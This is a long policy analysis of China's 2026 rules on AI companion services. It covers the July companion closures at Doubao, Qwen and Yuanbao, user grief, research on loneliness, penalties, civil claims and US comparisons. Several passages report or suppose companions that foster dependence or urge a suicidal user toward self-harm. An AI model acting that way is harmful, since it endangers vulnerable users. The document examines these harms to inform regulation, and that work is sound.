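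The provider would then tell the user before calling their contact, unless a warning seemed likely to make things worse. It would briefly explain the situation to the contact, advise them on what to do and give them the 12356 hotline number, since a frightened contact may need a counsellor too. If nobody answered and the danger was immediate, the employee would call the police.

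## Do the rules take support away from users?

The Measures allow adults to have AI companions, and Article 6 encourages providers to expand companionship for older people. Yet three of China's biggest AI assistants removed their companion features around 15 July 2026, and users lost characters they had confided in for months or years. The rules directly caused part of that loss, and the rest resulted from companies' own decisions, made mostly to avoid risk.

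### What changed in July

Tencent removed user-built characters from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao's users that it would close their custom "agents" (characters with a set personality, voice and memory) on 15 July. Alibaba announced on 4 July that Qwen's human-like agents would close on 10 July and that users would lose their settings and old conversations, according to ChinaTechNews's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026).

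Doubao kept its chat records in read-only form until 15 October and pointed users to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app. Reports differ on what users could take with them. Sixth Tone describes a three-month window for moving data to Maoxiang, while The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* states that users had to build a new character from scratch. The Economic Observer article *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (刘, 任 and colleagues, 2026) reports that some data could move but the memory of past conversations could not. Doubao had no button for exporting everything, so one user with tens of thousands of messages would have had to scroll through and tick them to save them.

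Nobody has published how many people are affected. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, but most may never have had a companion. The last count of its agents is from 2024, when the app had more than 8 million agents and 26 million monthly users. One person could create several agents, so that count is not a count of people.

Dedicated companion apps stayed open. MiniMax, which runs Xingye, told 刘 and colleagues that it planned no major changes. Other apps, such as EVE and MoMood, reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began checking identities. 钟 found that some platforms also lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.

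### What the rules required and what companies chose

| Subject | The Measures | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Companions for adults | Allowed, with safeguards | Yuanbao, Qwen and Doubao removed them |
| Companions for minors | No virtual partners or relatives: Article 14 | Maoxiang's minors' mode offers only four teaching characters |
| Identity | Age, and a guardian or emergency contact: Article 12 | EVE and MoMood also ask for a real name and identity number |
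| Minors' hours | Optional time limits: Article 14 | Some apps impose a night-time lock-out |
| Chat records | An option to copy them: Article 16 | Doubao allowed piecemeal copying; Qwen ended access at closure |
| Notice of closure | Advance notice, with no minimum period: Article 20 | Doubao gave 12 days; Qwen gave 6 for human-like agents |

The four characters in Maoxiang's minors' mode are a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a classical Chinese tutor, according to a Beijing Daily investigation cited in Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Article 14 might allow a friendly character who listens to a 16-year-old's worries, but the mode no longer offers one.

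Identity checks are easier to justify. The Measures don't require an identity card number, but Article 14 requires effective ways to identify minors, and asking people their age is not very effective. However, adults who confided under a nickname must now give their legal name, and the research on confidentiality and monitoring suggests that some may stop confiding.

The night-time lock-out could do more harm. A child who feels suicidal at midnight can't log in, so the provider never sees the message that would trigger Article 13. Apps with a lock-out could at least show the 12356 hotline on the login screen.

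### Why the assistants closed their companions

Doubao officially blamed the closures on a "product adjustment", but a ByteDance employee told 刘 and colleagues that the Measures were the direct cause. The employee said the platform had so many user-made agents that it could hardly meet the review requirements. Even agents designed as tools were a risk, because some users had turned an English-speaking coach into a romantic partner. That explains why Doubao and Qwen closed harmless agents along with the companions.

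Most explanations connect the closures with the ban on inducing dependence and the vague definition of emotional interaction. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told 崔 that the closures were closely linked to agents' long-term memory and role settings, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person. The bans on self-harm content and verbal abuse seem to have played little part, since a general assistant has to avoid both whether or not it offers companions.

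The internet observer Liu Dingding suggests in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) that the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Voice and images have made companions much more expensive to run than text chats. According to *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026), some users suspect the government's motive is to get women to have real boyfriends and more children. The Measures fit this theory poorly, since they ban virtual partners only for minors.

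The suddenness was largely the companies' choice. The regulators published the final text 96 days before it took effect, and ByteDance waited 84 days before telling Doubao's users. It may have spent that time looking for a way to keep the feature, but it could easily have warned users earlier that the feature might close. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026) also attributes much of the public anger to how some companies responded.

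Adults could still find another companion, though often a worse one for them. A Doubao user who tried Maoxiang told 刘 and colleagues that the app stopped the conversation after 15 to 20 minutes because her "energy" had run out. To continue, she could wait, watch advertisements or pay 25 yuan a month. Such an interruption could come at a very bad moment for someone in distress.

### Grief and addiction

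Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She told Fu that she cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a postgraduate, also 24 and surnamed Li, who spent nearly two years with a Doubao character based on Scaramouche from a video game. At one point she talked to him for more than five hours a day, and she says he pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. The two articles may well describe the same woman, so the coverage may be based on even fewer people than it seems.

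Ruirui, a secondary-school pupil with a leg condition whose classmates had verbally abused her, instructed her AI character not to look down on her. When she mentioned her leg, it described the two of them travelling abroad, with the character pushing her along at sunset, instead of constantly telling her to go to hospital. Understandably, she found this comforting. But a companion that responds this way could be dangerous if the user urgently needed treatment.

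The ban on virtual partners for minors would have ended some minors' relationships with their Doubao companions even if Doubao had kept the feature for adults. An Xu, a lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai, told The Information that she saw her companion as family, even as a lover.

Other accounts describe companions that made life worse. A woman surnamed Chen built a Doubao agent from her former boyfriend's background and recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that she became addicted to the chats and that they made her cling to the past. 钟 describes a boy who started talking to AI before school age. His mother was pleased at first that he had something like a friend, but he stayed up late to chat, lost interest in playing outside and became irritable.

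Xu Gaoyang, a psychotherapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, has noticed more adolescents who rely too heavily on AI conversations seeking help, according to Beijing Review's *Heart meets bot* (2026). A hospital team in Wenzhou surveyed more than 40,000 pupils and found that about 13% used AI so much that it disrupted their normal lives, as 浙江日报 reports in *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026). The figure covers AI use in general, and the article doesn't explain how the team measured disruption.

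Chen's story supports both sides of the argument. She considered herself addicted, yet when the agent disappeared she grieved, joined a users' rights group and paid to rebuild it elsewhere. People may miss something that helped them in much the same way as something they couldn't stop using, so a user's grief shows how strong the attachment was but not whether it was good for them.

These interviews show that some people suffered a painful loss and that some felt trapped beforehand, but not how common either experience was, because journalists look for striking cases and users who moved on easily have little to tell them. The complaint figures don't help much. 新京报's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) counted 344 complaints about agents on one platform by 15 July, but these included ordinary disputes over membership fees. None of the reporters followed users long enough to find out whether they turned to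 friends, found another app or became lonelier.

### Do companions help lonely or suicidal people?

The best-known evidence on suicide comes from Maples and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. For those students, losing Replika could have been dangerous. But the survey had no comparison group, and anyone the app had harmed might have quit using it before the survey. The survey also predates today's much more capable chatbots, so the 3% can't be applied to Doubao.

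De Freitas and colleagues provide stronger evidence on loneliness because they ran experiments. Talking to an AI companion reduced participants' loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching videos. In a further week-long study, participants felt less lonely after their conversations. A week is too short to show the effects of talking to the same character every night for two years.

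Surveys of longer-term users have produced conflicting results. The Next Web describes a survey of 612 people in mainland China who used companion apps. Heavier users were more attached, and more attached users were less lonely and reported greater wellbeing. A 2026 study of 1,131 Character.AI users linked intensive use for companionship to lower wellbeing, especially among people with few real-life contacts. *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that 237 of the Character.AI users also donated 4,664 conversations, with more than 460,000 messages, so the researchers could examine what people wrote as well as what they remembered.

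Neither survey can show cause and effect. Unhappy people may turn to a companion more often, which would make a helpful app look harmful. People who feel better may also be more willing to keep using an app and to praise it in a survey.

Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different types of conversation, in text or voice. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people. However, participants chose how long to chat, so this result is only a correlation.

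The short experiments and the studies of heavy use are compatible, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening while hours of it every day may leave less time for other people. That supports reminders and limits on manipulative design more than removing AI companions from everyone. It also suggests that the people who would lose most if a service closed are often those whose use looks most worrying, because they have few other people to talk to.

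### What earlier losses did to users

The communication researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time it closed in 2023. Before the shutdown, some distanced themselves from their character, while others told it what was going to happen. One planned a last scene in which the two sat on a sofa holding hands until the server shut down. Some users experienced the closure as a death, figuratively or literally. People who agreed to discuss their loss are probably more attached than the average user, but their accounts show what users can do with advance notice.

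Replika's users had no such chance in February 2023, when the app suddenly stopped erotic role play. De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion's identity had gone, and that this feeling was linked to mourning. Moderators of Replika's main Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources. The company later restored the feature for existing users, which a firm can do only if it keeps the old version.

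Yang's *‘Cyber heartbreak’ wave sweeps China social media* reports that Chinese users were also mourning companions before the Measures took effect, after upgrades made the companions colder or companies shut them down. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 caused similar grief, with no regulator involved, according to Sixth Tone's *Love in the Time of Algorithms*. Sudden loss is a risk of companion products in general, and strict rules can make it more likely by giving companies a reason to leave the market.

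Losing a companion could plausibly endanger vulnerable users, but none of this research measured whether suicide attempts or self-harm rose afterward. The July closures were a good opportunity to study this in China, but no results seem to have appeared.

### Is notice enough?

Article 20 requires a provider that stops a human-like service to tell users in advance or, if it can't, to promptly publish an announcement. It sets no minimum notice period, so an hour's warning might comply. It did not protect users of Yuanbao's or Qwen's human-like agents, because those agents closed before the Measures took effect.

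Notice is useful because the Soulmate users needed time to say goodbye, and people with long chat histories need time to save them. Article 16 requires providers to offer an option to copy chat records, although The Next Web writes that the Measures give users no right to take their data with them. Article 16 doesn't require copying to be quick, but a regulator could reasonably expect providers to supply everything in one file, since selecting 35,000 messages one by one is impractical.

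A right to move a character's settings and memories would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that the user recognised the result. The character depends on the company's model, memory system and safety rules as well as the user's work. Pan and Mou, who spent a year observing users of Chinese social chatbots online, report that users call shaping an agent through long conversations "kneading a person". Some Doubao users who rebuilt their characters elsewhere found that the voice, manner and memory were wrong, 爱范儿 reports.

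Article 20 also covers only the end of a service, but a company can replace the model, wipe the memory or make a virtual boyfriend distant without ending the service. 新京报 found a complaint in which a self-described minor said an app had repeatedly, and without notice, forced changes to a character they had paid for. If the character was a virtual partner, the app had to withdraw it from a minor, but it could still have explained why. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab call this kind of loss "ambiguous" because the account and chat records may survive after the familiar companion has gone. They propose that companion apps include a way to end the relationship, so that users can understand the change and say goodbye.

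The most serious omission concerns users in crisis. Article 20 doesn't require a provider to give users a hotline number before the service closes, or to watch more closely for distress after announcing the closure. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, 1,500 people who were already in danger would lose a confidant. Article 13 applies while the service is running, but once the chat has closed, the provider can no longer see that someone needs help.

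Regulators could fill much of this gap without new legislation. Article 10 makes providers responsible for safety throughout a service's life, including when it ends. The CAC could use it to ask providers for a closure plan that includes several weeks' notice, a full export and the 12356 number in the final conversations. During a long farewell, a character that begs the user not to leave could deepen the dependence that the Measures are meant to prevent, so the provider should have the character acknowledge the ending and encourage the user to tell someone about it.

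## Are the penalties and checks strong enough?

The largest fine in the Measures is 200,000 yuan, or about US$30,000. That is a trivial amount for ByteDance, yet ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all closed companion features before any regulator could impose a fine. Regulators can also order a service to stop, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules, removing them if necessary. Both threats probably matter more to a company than the fine. But regulators can punish only the failures they know about, and they may not learn of a missed crisis because it happens in a private chat.

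### From self-assessment to inspection

Under Article 22, a provider must assess the safety of its own service and send the report to the internet regulator of its province when:

- it launches a human-like service or adds related functions;
- new technology significantly changes the service;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- there are safety risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
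- the CAC or another department has specified a further case.

Regulators at provincial level or above can also demand an assessment when they think one is needed. Every new service must be assessed, however small, so the user thresholds matter mainly for services that grow and for those already running in July 2026. Maoxiang, with 4.7 million monthly users, had 47 times the monthly-user threshold.

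Latham & Watkins read the first trigger as requiring a report before launch. But the Measures contain no approval step, so a provider does not have to wait for the regulator's answer.

Article 23 requires the report to cover how the provider identifies users in extreme situations, responds to emergencies and manages intervention. It must also cover training data, protection of minors and older users, complaints, and the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service.

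Article 23 does not require providers to report how many crises their detectors missed in tests, how often they contacted a relative or how long that took. A useful report on crisis response would include these figures. Without them, a provider whose detector misses half of all indirect statements could truthfully report that it has a detection system and an emergency procedure. The provincial regulator shares the report with other departments, but nobody has to publish it.

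Under Article 27, the provincial regulator reviews the reports on paper each year and verifies the facts. If a provider hasn't done its assessment properly, the regulator must order a new one by a deadline and may inspect the company on site. From a paper review, the regulator can tell if a section on suicide is missing, but not whether the companion recognises a suicidal user.

Article 28 encourages providers to test their services in a state-backed "sandbox", a controlled testing environment. 董 and 汪 expect this to narrow the gap between what companies and regulators know. Taking part is voluntary, though, so the providers with the weakest safeguards can choose not to.

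App stores provide another check. Article 25 requires them to verify that a companion app has its safety assessment and filings, including the separate algorithm registration that Article 26 requires. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. A store can easily check that the documents exist but is poorly placed to judge their quality. A companion that runs on a website may also never be listed in a store.

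Article 29 allows regulators to summon a company's legal representative or main person in charge when they find a relatively large safety risk or after an incident, and the company must then correct the problem. This adds little to regulators' powers, because the Cybersecurity Law already provided for such summonses and Shanghai's regulator had used one against Zhumengdao in 2025.

### The penalties in Article 30

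The Measures' own penalties apply only where statutes and administrative regulations provide none:

| Situation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Any violation | Warning or public criticism, and an order to correct it; regulators may also have the provider suspend new registrations or related services |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Order to stop the service, with an optional fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
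| Danger to life or health, with harmful consequences | A fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

A provider that corrects an ordinary first violation therefore pays nothing. In the translation by シティユーワ法律事務所, the highest-level fine is compulsory and is added to another penalty, presumably the order to stop the service. If an AI companion urges a user to attempt suicide and the user is injured, the regulator would have to fine the provider at least 100,000 yuan. If the user ignores the same message, the fine is optional and at most half the maximum for a case with an injury.

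Article 30 does not fine individual managers. It also does not explain whether a thousand abusive replies count as one violation or many.

The fines in Article 30 are as high as the five departments could set on their own. The State Council's 2021 notice on administrative penalties, *关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知*, caps fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan where no statute or administrative regulation covers the matter. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan for violations that endanger life, health or financial security and have harmful consequences. Article 30 uses the same two figures and almost the same conditions.

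The fines are low because the Measures have a low legal rank, so they are weak evidence of how seriously the regulators take suicide. The ceiling could still rise in two ways. The notice allows higher fines with the State Council's approval, and it directs departments to seek a statute or administrative regulation if a fine first set in a departmental rule needs to continue and needs a higher legal basis.

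### Can regulators use the Cybersecurity Law instead?

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has much larger fines. Fang Yu, in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, calls it the main higher-ranking law on which departments base their rules for online content. Article 69 of the law punishes network operators that fail to stop banned information. The amounts below come from CSET's English translation.

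| Seriousness | Fine for the company | Fine for the people responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 500,000 yuan, from 50,000 (optional) | None |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | 50,000 to 200,000 yuan |
| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 200,000 to 1 million yuan |

The highest fine is 50 times the maximum in the Measures. At the middle level, regulators may also close the app or revoke the company's business licence, and at the top level they must impose a measure of this kind.

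It is doubtful whether these fines cover a chatbot's replies. They enforce a duty in Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law, which concerns information that users publish and that a statute or administrative regulation bans. Users do not publish a chatbot's private replies. For adults, the specific ban on glorifying suicide is in the Measures, which rank below statutes and administrative regulations.

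The fit is better for characters that users publish and for content aimed at minors. Many companion apps let users publish characters for others to talk to, and a character's public description is plainly user content. The State Council's regulations on protecting minors online already ban content that lures them into self-harm or suicide, so that ban has the necessary legal rank. Regulators could also use Article 52, which lets them order an operator to stop banned information, whoever wrote it. An operator that ignored the order would face the same fines.

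Article 69 punishes failures to deal with banned information, so it does not cover a provider's failure to call an emergency contact. If a breach of Article 13 of the Measures involves an adult, the fine is probably capped at 200,000 yuan.

Latham & Watkins' *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) predicts that in practice only operators of critical infrastructure will face the 10-million-yuan fines. This prediction is based on an example about network failures, so it is a poor guide to content cases, for which the law does not define the top level. The firm also notes that regulators may waive the penalty for a minor violation that harms nobody if the company corrects it promptly. Regulators generally have two years to discover a violation, or five if it harmed someone's life or health.

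The Personal Information Protection Law allows far larger fines for privacy violations, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases. A company could be fined 250 times as much for leaking what a user said about suicidal thoughts as for ignoring it. Its lawyers might therefore hesitate to approve a call to the user's mother, although the law's exception for emergencies should cover the call.

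### Enforcement so far

Regulators put pressure on companion apps before the Measures took effect. In April and May 2026, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters tested several apps, including EchoMe, Zhumengdao and Miaowu Xiaoshouji (喵呜小手机), and found sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip with one tap. On 28 May the internet regulator of Yuhang district in Hangzhou told the paper that it had pressed EchoMe to leave the app stores and correct its problems. EchoMe had not returned by 21 July, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). MoMood suspended its whole service on 21 May to make changes, and by mid-July its app asked minors for a guardian's details.

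The same article quotes Tian Feng, an AI researcher, on a Shanghai campaign that removed 14,000 unlawful AI agents. He takes the removals as evidence that platforms' own reviews had missed a great deal. The article does not date the campaign, so it is unclear whether any removals relied on the Measures.

When reporters went back to Miaowu Xiaoshouji after 15 July, it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) reports that the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online five days after the Measures took effect. The campaign's targets include AI apps with harmful characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. A second phase covers the checks on entering and leaving minors' mode and the apps offered in the minors' sections of app stores.

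No fine under Article 30 is publicly known. But most of the available coverage dates from the first weeks, and regulators may have acted later or without announcing it. The known cases mostly concern sexual content and weak age checks, which a reporter or inspector can find by opening the app. None concerns verbal abuse or a provider that failed to respond to a suicidal user.

The 2021 notice tells agencies to avoid campaign-style enforcement, yet the main national action known so far is a campaign. A campaign can quickly remove thousands of bad AI characters, but it is less suited to crisis response, which providers have to keep working at all times.

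The law professor Zhang Linghan told Southern Metropolis Daily that the greatest difficulty is that the threshold for intervention is unclear. Without a measurable standard, a regulator could easily penalise a company that has no crisis procedure, but would find it much harder to penalise one that misjudged a borderline message.

### What an injured user can claim

Fines go to the state, so an injured user has to bring a civil claim for compensation. A user whose health was damaged can sue for breach of contract and can also claim losses such as medical costs and missed earnings under the Civil Code. If someone dies, their close relatives can claim. Damages for mental suffering require serious harm.

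While abuse continues, a court order to stop it could be the most useful remedy, because the user can seek one without waiting for an injury.

Suppose the provider in the earlier example never rang the user's sister, and the user died that night. Her parents would normally have to prove four things: that the provider acted wrongly, that she suffered harm, that the provider's conduct caused the harm, and that the provider was at fault. The harm is clear, and Article 13 would help them prove wrongful conduct and fault. Cui Jingzi writes in 法治日报 that judges should also ask whether the risk was foreseeable and whether the provider's safeguards worked.

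Causation is much harder to prove, because the parents would have to show that a call would probably have made a difference, even though the sister might have been asleep or two hours away. The company could also point to an earlier illness or other influences, as OpenAI has done in the Raine case. If the complaint were about months of belittling messages, separating their effect from everything else in the user's life would be even harder.

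The parents could probably obtain the conversations. The Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives read and copy a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. The chats would not show when the detector raised an alert or who ignored it. A regulator's records could supply those details, and Cui notes that a party can submit them or ask the court to collect them. But if no regulator investigated, the parents could ask only for the company's records.

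The presumption of fault in personal-data claims would probably not help the parents, whose complaint is about a missed call. They could argue instead that the app was a defective product, so that they would not have to prove fault. The company would reply that it provides a service, which is the word the Measures use.

If the parents won in full, the company would owe them much more than the regulator's fine. Chinese courts normally set compensation for the death of someone under 60 at 20 years of average local urban income, which comes to more than 1 million yuan at the national average. A court could award less if it found the company only partly responsible.

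### California and New York

Two American states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, on 1 January 2026. The table relies mainly on the comparison by Xin and colleagues.

| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Soothe the user; in grave danger, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Protocol to avoid suicide and self-harm content, with referral to crisis services | Protocol for reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with referral to crisis services |
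| Public reporting | None | Published protocol, annual reports and public data | None |
| Who can sue or punish | Regulators; users under general civil law | Anyone who suffers actual harm from a violation | The state attorney general |
| Money | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan under the Measures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs | Civil penalties for each day |
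| Stopping the conduct | Regulator's order | Court injunction | Court injunction |

China requires the most of providers in a crisis, since neither state makes them contact anyone the user knows. But California makes it much easier for outsiders to see what a company does. Companies must publish their crisis protocol, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the detector missed most of them, so researchers would also need the protocol and some independent testing to interpret it. Even so, they could compare companies and ask why one made ten times as many referrals as another, which nobody outside the government can do with the Chinese reports.

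California's $1,000 minimum helps users whose loss is real but hard to value. A thousand users with one valid claim each could recover at least $1 million. The company also pays the legal costs if the user wins, which, together with the minimum, makes small cases worthwhile for lawyers. However, a user who suffered no harm can't sue, and the law requires a protocol but doesn't require the chatbot to catch every crisis.

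New York's legislators first planned to let users sue but then left enforcement to the attorney general. Xin and colleagues say an important reason was the risk of excessive litigation. The penalties, which go to a suicide-prevention fund, can reach $15,000 a day, so two days would cost a company about as much as the largest fine in the Measures. A provider without a crisis protocol cannot lawfully operate in New York. The weakness of this approach is that enforcement depends on one office's time and priorities.

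### Fines, lawsuits or closure?

A rough calculation shows how differently these threats affect a company. Suppose a companion service has a million users, of whom 100,000 pay 25 yuan a month, the price of a Maoxiang subscription. It earns 2.5 million yuan a month. Reading the filtered crisis alerts would take about six employees, as estimated earlier. If each costs 100,000 yuan a year, complying would cost the provider 600,000 yuan a year.

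The next table shows how likely discovery would have to be, in a given year, before skipping these checks cost more than doing them.

| Consequence of discovery | Cost to the provider | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine under the Measures | 200,000 yuan | Not enough even at 100% |
| Cybersecurity Law fine, top of the middle level | 2 million yuan | 30% |
| Service closed for two months | 5 million yuan | 12% |

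The salaries and the share of paying users are assumptions, and a real company would also care about its reputation and its users. But the results would stay in the same order even if the assumptions changed quite a lot. The fine alone gives this provider no financial reason to pay for the checks, but a two-month closure does if regulators catch at least one failure in eight.

Companies' actions in 2026 fit this. EchoMe was removed from the app stores for at least 54 days, apparently without a fine, and prepared a new version with age checks. The big platforms had too many user-made agents to review, and Tian argues that removing them from the main app was the cheapest way to comply. That explanation doesn't depend on the size of the fine. The closures are weaker evidence that the threat of a state shutdown influenced companies, since they may also have wanted to save money.

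Lawsuits can be expensive for companies, but they are slow. Character.AI settled the Garcia case in principle almost two years after Sewell Setzer's death. Xin and colleagues report that the company also promised new safety features for users under 18. The Raine case has still not gone to trial. In China, a family would have to overcome the problems of proof described above before a company paid anything, so lawsuits probably add little pressure for now. One advantage over regulators is that bereaved parents have a reason to pursue cases that no official has noticed.

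Closing a service has serious drawbacks because it cuts off everyone who relies on it. A company that runs a general assistant can avoid the risk of closure by dropping its companions, but that doesn't make any companion safer. Regulators may also hesitate to close a popular app over a failure that affected a few users. The 2021 notice forbids agencies from ordering blanket closures across a region or industry without establishing the facts.

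Suspending new registrations is a better first step. Article 30 allows it for any violation, so the regulator need not wait for a refusal or an injury. The provider would be unable to add users, a serious loss for a young app, but existing users would keep their companions. The regulator could lift the suspension once the provider passed a test of its crisis response.

Any of these penalties would work better if violations were more likely to be caught. Each month, a provincial regulator could have testers pose as distressed users on a few apps, unannounced, and check whether the companion encouraged them to seek help and whether anyone called the emergency contact. Article 29 already requires providers to cooperate with lawful inspections, so this would probably need no new rule.
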